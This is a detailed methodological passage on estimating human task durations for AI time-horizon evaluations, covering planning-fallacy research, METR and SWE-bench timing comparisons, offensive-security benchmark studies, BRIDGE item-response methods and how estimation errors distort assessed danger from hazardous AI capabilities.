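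The observers of the computer assignment seem to have avoided this. Buehler and colleagues suggest that they were assessing the credibility of another student's prediction, which led them to look for obstacles. A panel estimating the time for a weapons step has no planner's optimistic prediction to doubt. The experts may start making up a plan themselves, and their estimates could then be closer to the participants' than to the observers'.

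Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed faulty memory as a rival explanation. They argued that people do consult the past when predicting how long a task will take, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. People misjudge past and future durations in similar ways, which supports this explanation. Three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) also support it, because people predicted more accurately after learning their own or other people's measured durations.

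METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools shows how badly people can misjudge the time taken by work they have just finished. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025 and doesn't show how those of late 2026 affect speed. The misjudgment is still relevant because the developers were comparing two durations, as experts do when they judge how much longer a hazardous task would take than an analogue. Even after working both ways, they underestimated the ratio of time with AI to time without it by a factor of about 1.5.

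Memory can't fully explain these errors, because people can know their history and still disregard it. The students with the computer assignment recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, yet those in the ordinary condition predicted finishing several days before it. Reminding students of their record made almost no difference. The bias disappeared only in a group that also had to describe how they might finish this assignment at their usual time. That group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, although the individual predictions were off by as much as before. The students predicted dates, whereas the memory theory concerns durations, so both explanations may be right about different mistakes.

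For hazardous work, the memory explanation applies to tasks the expert has done before. A microbiologist who remembers a 30-hour procedure as 20 hours will carry the mistake into an estimate for a similar weapons step. Showing the expert a measured time for a harmless analogue should correct that part of the error, but not errors about steps that nobody on the panel has done.

The findings on motivation apply less directly to experts who will never do the task they are estimating. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier filing dates than others did, but filed no earlier. In another experiment, people who could earn money by folding paper quickly predicted shorter times, but were no faster. The experts have no such reason to hope that the task will be quick.

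People who estimate times may have motives other than accuracy. Waiters overstate the wait for a table because customers get angry when they wait longer than promised. A biosecurity expert who dreads giving false reassurance has reason to name a short time, while one who dislikes alarmism has reason to name a long one. The effects of such motives could cancel out on a varied panel, but not if organisers recruited everyone from one side of a policy dispute.

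Some professional jobs overrun because customers choose optimistic bids, even when the estimators are unbiased. In an example from Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, ten painters bid to paint a house. Each is as likely to overestimate the job as to underestimate it, but the customer chooses the lowest price. If all the painters would need the same time and their estimates are log-normal with σ = 0.3, the job will typically take about 1.6 times as long as the lowest estimate. Customers would wrongly conclude that painters in general are too optimistic.

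Part of the overrun in commercial software arises because clients choose the lowest bid. Estimates for hazardous tasks avoid this effect as long as evaluators combine every expert's answer, so correcting them by the full software overrun would make them too long. But evaluators who take the shortest of ten experts' times as a cautious worst case reintroduce the effect, because they are selecting the lowest estimate. They should not present that figure as the time the task would probably take.

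## How estimates compare with measured times in software and security tasks

The most direct evidence about evaluators' own estimates comes from tasks that someone has both estimated and timed. There are few such tasks, and most are in software. The comparisons in security are indirect.

### Software issues and their labels

SWE-bench Verified, a common test for AI systems, consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Contractors gave each issue one of four labels for how long they expected a fix to take. Kwa and colleagues checked two of these labels with seven timed attempts at six issues.

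| Label | Issues timed | Nominal time | Measured times | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 4 | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 | 120 minutes | All between 2 and 3 hours | 131.6 minutes |

The bias factor is about 8.4 for the short issues and 1.1 for the long ones. The 8.4 depends on a nominal time of 3.9 minutes for the short issues. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each label's two ends, which gives 3.9 only if the shortest label starts at one minute. If it started at five minutes, the nominal time would be 8.7 minutes and the bias factor 3.8. The contractors estimated only "under 15 minutes", and compared with that limit the factor is at least 2.2. There were also only four short issues, so if such times are log-normal, a 90% range for the typical time runs from about 9 to 116 minutes.

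Much of the gap probably reflects familiarity with the code. The labels are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the project, but METR's baseliners had no such preparation. When METR timed contractors and maintainers on its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An eightfold gap could therefore arise even if every label were right for an engineer who had that preparation.

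The longer issues fit this explanation. Suppose a newcomer needs half an hour to find the relevant code, however large the fix. Adding that half hour turns 3.9 minutes into 34 and 120 minutes into 150, both fairly close to the measured averages. If the contractors had instead misjudged all work by a factor of 8.4, the longer issues would have taken about 17 hours.

Contractors' misjudgment may still explain some of the difference, because the issues they gave the lowest label inevitably include some whose difficulty they missed. To separate this from the effect of baseliners' unfamiliarity with the projects, METR would have to give them a few hours with each project before timing them.

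This fixed overhead matters when adding up the times of short steps. If ten newcomers each made one five-minute fix, their times, including the overhead, would total nearly six hours, while one newcomer who made all ten in the same project might need only 80 minutes.

The labels also distorted the apparent speed of AI progress. Kwa and colleagues calculated 50% time horizons for six AI models on both sets of tasks:

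| AI model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The time horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. If every task time were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but here the error shrank as the tasks got longer.

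The six timings allow a rough correction. Between the two labels that METR checked, the nominal time doubles about five times (from 3.9 to 120 minutes), while the measured time doubles only twice (from 33 to 132 minutes). Five nominal doublings at 70 days each take 350 days, so the measured time doubles about every 175 days, which is much closer to METR's figure of 143 days.

### How far individual estimates miss

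A single estimate can be further off than the average bias. In an online discussion of METR's method, Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and baseliners' times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the baseliners' average. This figure is second-hand and Barry was unsure of it, but no better one seems to be public.

If the errors are log-normal and the estimates are too long as often as too short, Barry's figure implies a standard deviation of 1.3 on the natural-log scale. The 90% range would then run from about a ninth of the estimate to nine times the estimate. Some of that scatter would come from the measured times, since an average of four people is uncertain. If differences between people have σ = 1 on the same scale, removing their contribution narrows the range to between a seventh of the estimate and seven times the estimate.

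Errors like these are a problem even if they average out because, as Barry notes, they change the 80% time horizon. When times are noisy, some tasks with short estimates actually take a long time, and AI systems fail at them. The success rate then seems to fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

The system in the earlier example had a one-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6. If every task time had errors of the size Barry describes, the fitted slope would be roughly 0.5. The 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to about 9.

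Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) contains a much larger comparison, which tested whether the company's AI model Claude could judge how long people's work takes. Anthropic took 1,000 tickets (short requests for a change) from open-source projects that had recorded both the developers' estimates and the time they then spent. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only each ticket's title and description and asked for a number of hours with no explanation.

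| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tickets with their actual times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures how well an estimator ranks tickets by how long they took. The correlation of logarithms also depends on how much longer one ticket took than another. Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers', which is fair for the ordering. But on the logarithmic scale, the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's for 21%.

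Even the developers' estimates leave a lot of uncertainty. If the tickets' times are log-normal with σ = 1.5, 90% of them lie between a twelfth of the median and twelve times it. Knowing the developer's estimate, and correcting it for any consistent bias, would narrow that range to a factor of about 6 in each direction, and knowing Claude's would narrow it to a factor of about 9.

These correlations do not measure bias. Someone whose estimates were always a third of the true time would still have a correlation of 1. Anthropic's report gives no bias factor for either group.

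The developers also had advantages that a panel on hazardous work would lack. They knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took, and some may have adjusted their work to fit their estimates. A panel given a brief description of an unfamiliar step is in a position more like Claude's.

Claude's estimates covered too narrow a range. They were too long for short tickets and too short for long ones, and tended to be too long overall. Some narrowing is reasonable because, with a correlation of 0.46, the estimates with the smallest average error would be spread only 46% as widely as the actual times on the logarithmic scale. But if evaluators have other reasons to believe that a task is unusually long, such an estimate will probably be too short.

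### Two studies of offensive security

Security has no public comparison as direct as the tickets. The nearest thing is a pair of studies by overlapping teams.

The first study (Peters, 2025) had 552 tasks, of which only the 40 Cybench challenges had recorded times. For 200 very short terminal commands, Peters timed a few by hand and estimated the rest. For the other 312 tasks, Peters estimated some reference tasks, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process.

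Peters acknowledges relying more on AI as the tasks became longer and more complex. The original plan was to collect submission times from old competition websites, but most of the sites had disappeared or were inaccessible. Peters and Jack Payne later announced that they would pay a security expert for better estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times where these existed.

The second study came from Lyptus Research in 2026. In a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus offered to pay professionals for "real-world time data" on tasks matched to their skills. A collaborator's talk abstract, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (Miller, 2026), describes human participants and AI models attempting tasks of increasing length. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes the result as 291 tasks with "time estimates calibrated by 10 offensive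 cybersecurity professionals". The final times therefore seem to combine timing and judgment.

None of these accounts compares the professionals' estimates with their measured times, so they don't provide a bias factor. According to The Decoder, Lyptus has published all its data, and anyone could calculate a bias factor if the data include both estimated and measured times for the same tasks.

The two studies' ranges of times allow a weaker comparison. The Lyptus figures below come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary.

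| Task set | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' competitions) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university competitions) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
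| Cybench (professional competitions) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The shortest time rose in every set, and the longest Cybench time fell by three quarters. Both changes could plausibly be corrections of the errors in first-solve times, but experts who are unsure also tend to give answers near the middle of the range. Lyptus also used far fewer tasks from these sets. If it dropped the easiest and hardest, the ranges would have changed even with no times revised.

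The change in the headline result is also hard to interpret. Peters reported a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes for the best models, while Lyptus reported 3.1 and 3.2 hours for the best models, about 31 times as long. More accurate task times explain only part of that increase.

The best models in the Lyptus study came out eight to ten months after those that Peters tested. Lyptus found that time horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so model improvement over that gap would account for a factor of about three. This leaves a factor of about ten to be explained by the other differences between the studies.

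The test conditions could explain much of the rest. Peters allowed the models 25 actions on the harder competition tasks. Lyptus gave them two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. When Lyptus raised this limit to ten million for GPT-5.3 Codex, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4, although the task times stayed the same. If moving from Peters's limits to Lyptus's had a similar effect, better task times, different tasks and repeated attempts would have to explain only a factor of about three.

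A cleaner test would apply both sets of times to the same AI results. Both studies ran OpenAI's o3, so someone could use its successes and failures on the shared tasks to calculate its time horizon with each set. AISI could get even better evidence by asking other experts to estimate how long the narrow cyber tasks it has already timed would take, without showing them the measured times. It would then learn how far to trust its estimates for the tasks it has not timed.

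### Inferring times from AI results

When nobody has timed a task, evaluators can try to infer its time from which AI models succeed at it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treat AI models as the students and tasks as the questions:

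P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, σ is the same function as in METR's formula, θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The task's discrimination, a, determines how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2.

METR's formula looks similar, but METR takes the difficulty from human times, while BRIDGE estimates it from the AI results.

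Difficulty on this scale has no natural unit, because adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To turn it into time, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to METR's tasks, which have human times:

ln h = k·b + c

Here h is the human time, and k and c are the slope and intercept of the line. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by 2.26. If one task takes 30 minutes and another is three units harder, the second should take 30 × 2.26³ minutes, or about 5.8 hours.

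The line fits well, with an R² of 0.81, meaning that difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. But METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, and even a rough method can achieve a high R² over a range that wide. If the natural logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 3, which seems about right for such a set, about 90% of actual times would fall between a ninth of the predicted time and nine times it. Some of the human times used to fit the line are also researchers' estimates rather than measurements.

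Collecting more AI results would probably not help much. Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of models and tasks, but when they removed half of those results and recalculated the task difficulties, the rank correlation with the original difficulties was still above 0.97.

#### The tests on other tasks

On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predictions rose with each longer time label and matched the labels better than the other methods' predictions did. But the labels are also estimates, and METR's timings suggest that the shortest one is far too low for someone new to the code. A method that closely matches that label would therefore probably underestimate a newcomer's time.

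Compared with Cybench's recorded first-solve times, the predictions had an R² of 0.45, and 92.3% of them were between half and double the recorded time. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so that percentage must be 12 out of 13, 24 out of 26 or 36 out of 39.

The 92.3% is less impressive than it looks. If the errors are roughly log-normal, an R² as low as 0.45 implies that the challenges in the test had similar first-solve times, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 1.7 of the typical time. Someone who guessed that typical time for every challenge would then have been within a factor of two about 81% of the time. Alternatively, one or two very large misses may have pulled R² down.

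The match between the predictions and first-solve times is also odd, because BRIDGE learned its time scale from METR's professionals, who should be several times slower than the winners of a large contest. So BRIDGE's predictions were probably much too short for a typical professional. One possible reason is that AI models are unusually good at public competition challenges. Peters considers it nearly certain that many of the challenges were in the models' training data.

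#### Rating AI with times inferred from AI

The main objection to BRIDGE is that it is circular. Suppose a step takes skilled people 40 hours, but AI models do it easily because their training data covered it well. BRIDGE might estimate that it takes one hour. An evaluator who relied on that estimate would conclude that AI had completed another one-hour task, when it had done a week of skilled work.

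The same error can affect a whole field. If AI models do as well on security tasks as on software tasks two units easier, BRIDGE will underestimate all the security times by a factor of about five relative to software. Evaluators of hazardous work particularly want to know whether AI is unusually good at it, and BRIDGE would hide such an advantage by underestimating how long the work takes humans.

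Kwa and colleagues based task difficulty on human times partly so they could calculate each system's time horizon separately. When difficulty is based on AI results instead, one system's score can change because others did better or worse.

Liu and colleagues also found that time horizons double about every six months. They describe this as independent support for METR's result, but it is only partly independent, because they used METR's times to derive the line that converts difficulty into hours, and their argument for using a straight line assumes the exponential growth that METR had reported.

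#### Tasks that no AI can solve

BRIDGE also needs tasks that some models solve and others fail. If every model solves a task, b could be any low number. If every model fails, b could be any high number, so Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved. Their test therefore doesn't show how well BRIDGE would do on the hardest challenges.

Evaluators can't use the method for most weapons work. A language model can't carry out a physical laboratory step by itself, and having dozens of models attempt a hazardous computer-based step could produce dozens of hazardous answers.

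BRIDGE may still help evaluators check estimates for harmless tasks and permitted intrusion tasks. If an expert says a task takes 2 hours and the AI results suggest 40, the evaluators have reason to question the estimate or look for a fault in the task. They can do that without using the 40 hours to rate any AI system.

### Asking language models directly

A simpler approach is to ask a language model how long a task would take a person. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, giving each model the full task description and some reference points.

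On Cybench, both models put the challenges in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently longer than the first-solve times. The models had been asked how long an expert would take, while the first-solve times came from the fastest of several hundred teams. Their estimates might therefore be closer than BRIDGE's to the time a professional would need, but checking this would require timing professionals on the same challenges.

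On SWE-bench Verified, the two models' estimates, like Claude's on the tickets, covered too narrow a range and separated the longer categories poorly. All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates were already closer to the actual times than those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

Estimates that span too narrow a range can also distort trends. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used human times estimated by language models and found that time horizons doubled roughly every five months, fairly close to METR's figure of seven. This similarity doesn't show that the estimated times were right, because if language models halve the range of times on a logarithmic scale, a time horizon that really doubles every two and a half months will appear to double every five. The post acknowledges that separating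 real effects from artefacts of the estimates is hard.

SaferAI's researchers used language models to simulate experts for the attack scenarios that their human panel did not cover. Murray and colleagues explain that critics often say quantitative risk assessment is hard to scale, and that the simulated experts were an experiment in solving this problem.

Simulated experts may agree with one another and still be wrong. When Anthropic asked Claude about the same conversations in different words, the answers correlated with each other at 0.89 to 0.93, about twice Claude's correlation with the actual ticket times. Telling a language model to answer as a penetration tester and then as a professor does not give it the experience of either. If the errors of ten simulated experts had a correlation of 0.9, the experts would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts under the formula for overlapping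 expertise, and mixing their answers would give a range that was much too narrow.

SaferAI's simulated experts also estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, which can rarely be checked against a true figure, but estimates of task times are easier to test. A human panel tires after 20 or 30 questions, while a language model can estimate times for hundreds of tasks whose true times the evaluators already know. The evaluators could then measure how much the model narrows the range and correct for it on similar tasks. To apply that correction to a weapons step, they would have to assume it also holds for work that nobody has timed.

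## Correcting, combining and reporting an estimate

To correct the estimated time for a hazardous task, evaluators have to rely on errors that people made on other tasks. The usual method is to multiply the estimate by a bias factor from comparable tasks that someone estimated and later timed. The factor should be the geometric mean of the ratios of measured to estimated time. If one task takes three times as long as estimated and another takes a third as long, the geometric mean is 1. The ordinary average is 1.67, which would wrongly suggest that the estimators were too optimistic.

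The number of comparable tasks needed depends on how much the errors vary. METR compared its researchers' estimates with times that baseliners later achieved, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. This is better evidence than the second-hand figure Barry recalled, and the errors are somewhat smaller. METR puts the standard deviation of the errors at 1.05 on the natural-log scale. A panel may do better than a single researcher, so the table also shows a standard deviation of 0.6. The measured bias factor is 1.5 in every case.

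| Comparable tasks | 90% range for the true bias factor, errors of 0.6 | Same, errors of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 to 2.0 | 0.9 to 2.6 |
| 40 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

If the errors are as large as METR's, ten comparisons can't establish that the estimates are too short, so a partial correction is reasonable. If evaluators thought beforehand that the panel's true bias factor was 90% likely to lie between 0.5 and 2, they should estimate it at about 1.3 after ten such comparisons, instead of 1.5.

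Past errors also show how wide the range should be. A panel might estimate 60 hours, with a 90% range of 25 to 142. If its earlier estimates missed by as much as METR's did, the range would have to run from about 11 to 338 hours to contain the true duration 90% of the time, even with no consistent bias.

### When to leave an estimate alone

A bias factor can be applied to new estimates only if the same kind of people made both sets of estimates, from similar information, for tasks of similar length. For example, applying the factor of 8.4 for short SWE-bench Verified issues would count unfamiliarity with the code twice if the panel had already estimated times for a newcomer. A factor from unaided guesses is also unsuitable for experts who have seen an analogue's measured time, because that information may already have removed much of the error.

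Most steps in weapons work have no comparable task, since harmless laboratory tasks leave out difficulties such as secrecy. It seems best to leave the main estimate uncorrected and print beside it any version corrected with harmless tasks.

### Reference classes and official uplifts

Reference class forecasting uses the whole spread of past errors, not just their average. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, British guidance on transport projects, describes it as predicting the outcome of a planned action from the actual outcomes of similar ones. The method puts Kahneman's outside view into practice.

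An evaluator could apply it to task times in three steps:

1. Collect tasks like the target that someone estimated and then timed.
2. Sort the ratios of measured to estimated time.
3. Multiply the new estimate by the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of those ratios.

If those percentiles were 0.4, 1.4 and 5, an estimate of 60 hours would become 84 hours, with an 80% range of 24 to 300.

British officials have to make corrections of this kind. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's rules for appraising public spending, they must increase their estimates of costs and timescales to allow for optimism. They should base the increase on their own organisation's average past errors, and may use generic percentages only if they have no such record. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists the generic percentages, which come from a 2002 study of large public projects by the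 consultancy Mott MacDonald. These are the ones for the duration of works:

| Type of project | Upper uplift | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 54% | 10% |

The upper figure is the average past overrun at the outline stage of a project, so many projects overran by more. Officials start from it and reduce it only after an independent check that they have dealt with a known cause of delay. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with an estimated building time of 28 months starts with a 39% uplift, which gives 38.9 months. Choosing experienced contractors, investigating the site and three other measures remove about a quarter of the uplift, which reduces the forecast to 36.3 months.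 The percentages are old but still current. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), published in June, takes its uplift for the cost of a civil engineering project from the same guidance.

None of these percentages belongs in an estimate for a hazardous task, because they describe elapsed time on construction and procurement projects, whose planners often want approval. The Green Book also defines a central estimate as the most likely value, which is usually shorter than the median that a panel should give. The Treasury's procedure is more useful than its numbers, especially the rule against reducing a correction unless someone can justify the reduction.

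### Margins for work that can only be rehearsed

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because they can't set a power station on fire to time its operators' response. Some American plants rely on staff leaving the control room during a fire to work equipment by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide for its staff who review such plans, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if someone can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions.

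A rehearsal leaves out smoke, radiation, toxic gas and much of the stress, and some actions are unsafe to perform while the reactor is running. The NRC therefore looks for enough time beyond what the rehearsal took to cover these differences and to let people recover from a first mistake. To decide how much, it convened an expert panel twice in the spring of 2004. In one scenario, the panel took a base time for each step and added time for the conditions that would slow people down.

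Evaluators could do the same with a simulated intrusion, starting from the measured time on a network without defenders and asking experts how many hours defenders would add. But the NRC adds time as a safety margin because slow operators are dangerous. Adding a margin to an attacker's time would understate the danger by making the attack look harder. Attackers also don't need to be reliable. If they can keep trying, one success in three attempts may be enough.

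A fixed margin doesn't show how often it would be too small. The NRC has funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study ways to determine the probability that a task takes longer than the time available. Evaluators can calculate a similar probability whenever an estimate includes a range that reflects its actual uncertainty.

### Combining estimates from different methods

Evaluators may have two estimates for one task, such as 90 hours from an analogue and 40 hours from a panel that estimated it directly. They should correct each separately before combining them, because the two methods probably have different biases. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the best weight for each estimate's logarithm is 1/s², where s is its standard deviation on the log scale.

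With s = 0.63 for the analogue and 1.05 for the panel, the analogue gets 74% of the weight. The combined estimate is about 73 hours, with a 90% range of 30 to 177. If the same people supplied the analogue's ratio and the direct estimate, the errors in the two estimates may well have a correlation of 0.5. The same weights would then give a range of 25 to 211 hours, which is proportionally no narrower than the analogue's own range. A large disagreement between methods is also a reason to check whether they describe the same task before averaging their results.

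Because of BRIDGE's circularity, times that evaluators infer from AI results should stay out of the combination if its purpose is to rate AI.

### How errors reach the time horizon

If every task in a set takes k times its recorded time, every true time horizon is k times the calculated one, and the doubling time doesn't change.

Errors that vary with the length of the task are more troublesome. A simple way to describe them is:

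true time = a·(estimated time)^b

When b is below 1, the estimates are spread too widely, and when b is above 1, they are too close together. An AI system's 50% horizon follows the same formula, because it is itself a task time. If the calculated horizon doubles every D days, then after d days:

calculated horizon = h₀·2^(d/D)

true horizon = a·h₀^b·2^(bd/D)

Here h₀ is the calculated horizon at the start. The true horizon therefore doubles every D/b days.

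Two bias factors are enough to find b. If the factor is B₁ for short tasks and B₂ for long ones, and the long tasks' estimates are R times the short tasks', then:

b = 1 + ln(B₂/B₁)/ln R

For the two SWE-bench Verified labels that Kwa and colleagues checked, B₁ is 8.4, B₂ is 1.1 and R is about 31, so b is about 0.40. The 70-day doubling time becomes about 173 days, close to the result of the earlier rough correction.

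The same formula, with a = 19 when times are in minutes, can convert each AI model's SWE-bench horizon. If the correction works, the ratio of a model's converted horizon to its horizon on METR's tasks should be roughly the same for every model.

| AI model | SWE-bench horizon ÷ METR horizon, as calculated | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 0.14 | 2.4 |
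| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| o1 | 1.31 | 2.4 |

The uncorrected ratios differ by a factor of ten and the corrected ones by a factor of two, so after correction the two sets of tasks give roughly the same rate of AI improvement. The corrected horizons are still typically 2.6 times METR's, perhaps because SWE-bench issues are easier for AI than METR's tasks of the same length.

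All of this depends on six timed tasks. The 90% range for the typical time of the short issues is 9 to 116 minutes, which would give a corrected doubling time of about 90 days to more than five years. If the shortest label started at five minutes instead of one, b would be 0.53 and the doubling time 133 days. The rough match with the 143 days on METR's own tasks is encouraging but could easily be luck.

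The formula is also unsafe to use outside the range that Kwa and colleagues checked. It shortens every estimate above about 140 minutes and would cut an eight-hour estimate to less than four hours, although nobody timed an issue that long.

#### Why a wide range of tasks protects the trend

A METR researcher argues that errors that vary with task length would hardly affect METR's long-run doubling time, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. The formula for b supports this. If the bias factor rose steadily from 1 for the shortest tasks to 2 for the longest, b would be 1.08, and the long-run doubling time would fall from 207 days to 193.

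The measured rate of recent progress is more vulnerable to this error, because the latest AI systems differ mainly on the longest tasks, most of which have no human timings. Suppose the ratio of true to estimated time showed the same rise from 1 to 2, but between tasks estimated at 2 hours and at 16 hours. Then b would be 1.33 over that range, and an apparent doubling time of 120 days would correspond to a true doubling time of 90 days.

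### Random errors and uneven difficulty

Random errors in task times lower 80% horizons. According to METR, they also raise the 50% horizons of the most capable systems, because those systems' results depend on the longest tasks. To estimate how much, METR added more random error to its task times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. Giving every AI system the same slope lowered the uncorrected 50% horizon, and the correction then reduced it by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The agreement is reassuring, but the extrapolation is fragile, because adding about as much error as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. For the most capable systems, METR can't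 rule out a true reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%. For systems before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction had little effect on 50% horizons.

Even with perfect task times, some horizons would be more informative than others. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

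In that flat stretch, recording 5 minutes for a task that takes 20 barely affects predictions of whether an AI system will succeed. But a slight change in the system's results can move its horizon by many minutes, and for some systems the reanalysis gave horizons outside METR's original 95% ranges. The stretch may be flat partly because baseliners spent time on instructions and submission in the shorter of these tasks.

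Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship above 30 minutes to continue beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. An evaluator who estimates that a weapons step takes 200 hours can't assume that the difference in difficulty between it and a 100-hour task is the same as between a two-hour task and a one-hour task.

### Which error is unsafe

Whether a time is dangerously wrong when it is too short or too long depends on how evaluators use it.

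| Use of the estimated time | If it is too short | If it is too long |
|---|---|---|
| The hazardous task is in the set that determines the AI system's horizon | The horizon is too short, and the danger looks smaller | The horizon is too long, and the danger looks greater |
| Evaluators compare the task with a horizon measured on benign tasks | The danger looks nearer | The danger looks further off |

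If every time estimate for a set of hazardous tasks is a quarter of the true time, an AI system that can do 16-hour tasks will appear to have a four-hour horizon. A developer who applies safeguards only at a horizon of eight hours or more would not apply them to this system.

When an estimate is compared with a benign horizon, overestimating how long the task takes makes the danger seem further away than it is. The error in timing is the horizon's doubling time multiplied by log₂(estimated time ÷ true time). If a 40-hour intrusion is estimated at 160 hours, and horizons double every 5.7 months, as Lyptus found for offensive security, the danger will seem about 11 months too far away.

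Whether a short or a long estimate is cautious depends on its use. Taking the shortest of ten experts' answers errs towards safety when the estimate is compared with a benign horizon, but towards danger when it is used in a test set. A Treasury-style uplift, which lengthens the estimate, does the reverse. Evaluators should therefore publish the central estimate and the range without a hidden margin, so that each decision-maker can use whichever end is cautious for their purpose.

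Some errors cancel. If the horizon and the hazardous task's time both come from the same panel, and the panel's estimates are all half the true times, the ratio of task time to horizon is still right, and so is the predicted success rate. Correcting only the horizon or only the task's time would make the ratio wrong.

A time horizon measured on benign tasks may also be the wrong comparison, even if the estimated task time is accurate. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. An error of that size would be much larger than most mistakes in a panel's estimate, so the benign tasks should be of the same kind as the hazardous one.

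### A completed record

Readers of an estimate need to know how wrong it could be before the conclusion changes. HM Treasury calls the value at which it changes a switching value. In one of its worked examples, a project with an initial cost of £2 million stops being worthwhile if that cost reaches £2.582 million. An evaluator can find the switching value for a task time in the same way, and also show what happens if the time is half or double the estimate.

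The record below is for an imaginary intrusion and an imaginary AI system. It uses the 30-hour analogue and the ratio of 2 from the earlier example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion to test | The AI system has less than a 20% chance of completing the task unaided |
| Task | Starting with an ordinary employee's account on a company network of 20 machines with an active security team, obtain a copy of a file that only administrators can read |
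| Person and tools | A penetration tester with five years' experience who has never seen this network, with the usual tools but no AI |
| Time | Working hours from first login, as the geometric mean for people who succeed, to match the tasks behind the AI system's horizon |
| Method | Measured time on a copy of the network without defenders, multiplied by the experts' ratio |
| Measured part | 30 hours, from ten successful baseliners (90% range 18 to 50) |
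| Judged part | A ratio of 2 (90% range 1 to 4), from nine experts with equal weights after two private rounds |
| Estimate before correction | 60 hours (90% range 25 to 142) |
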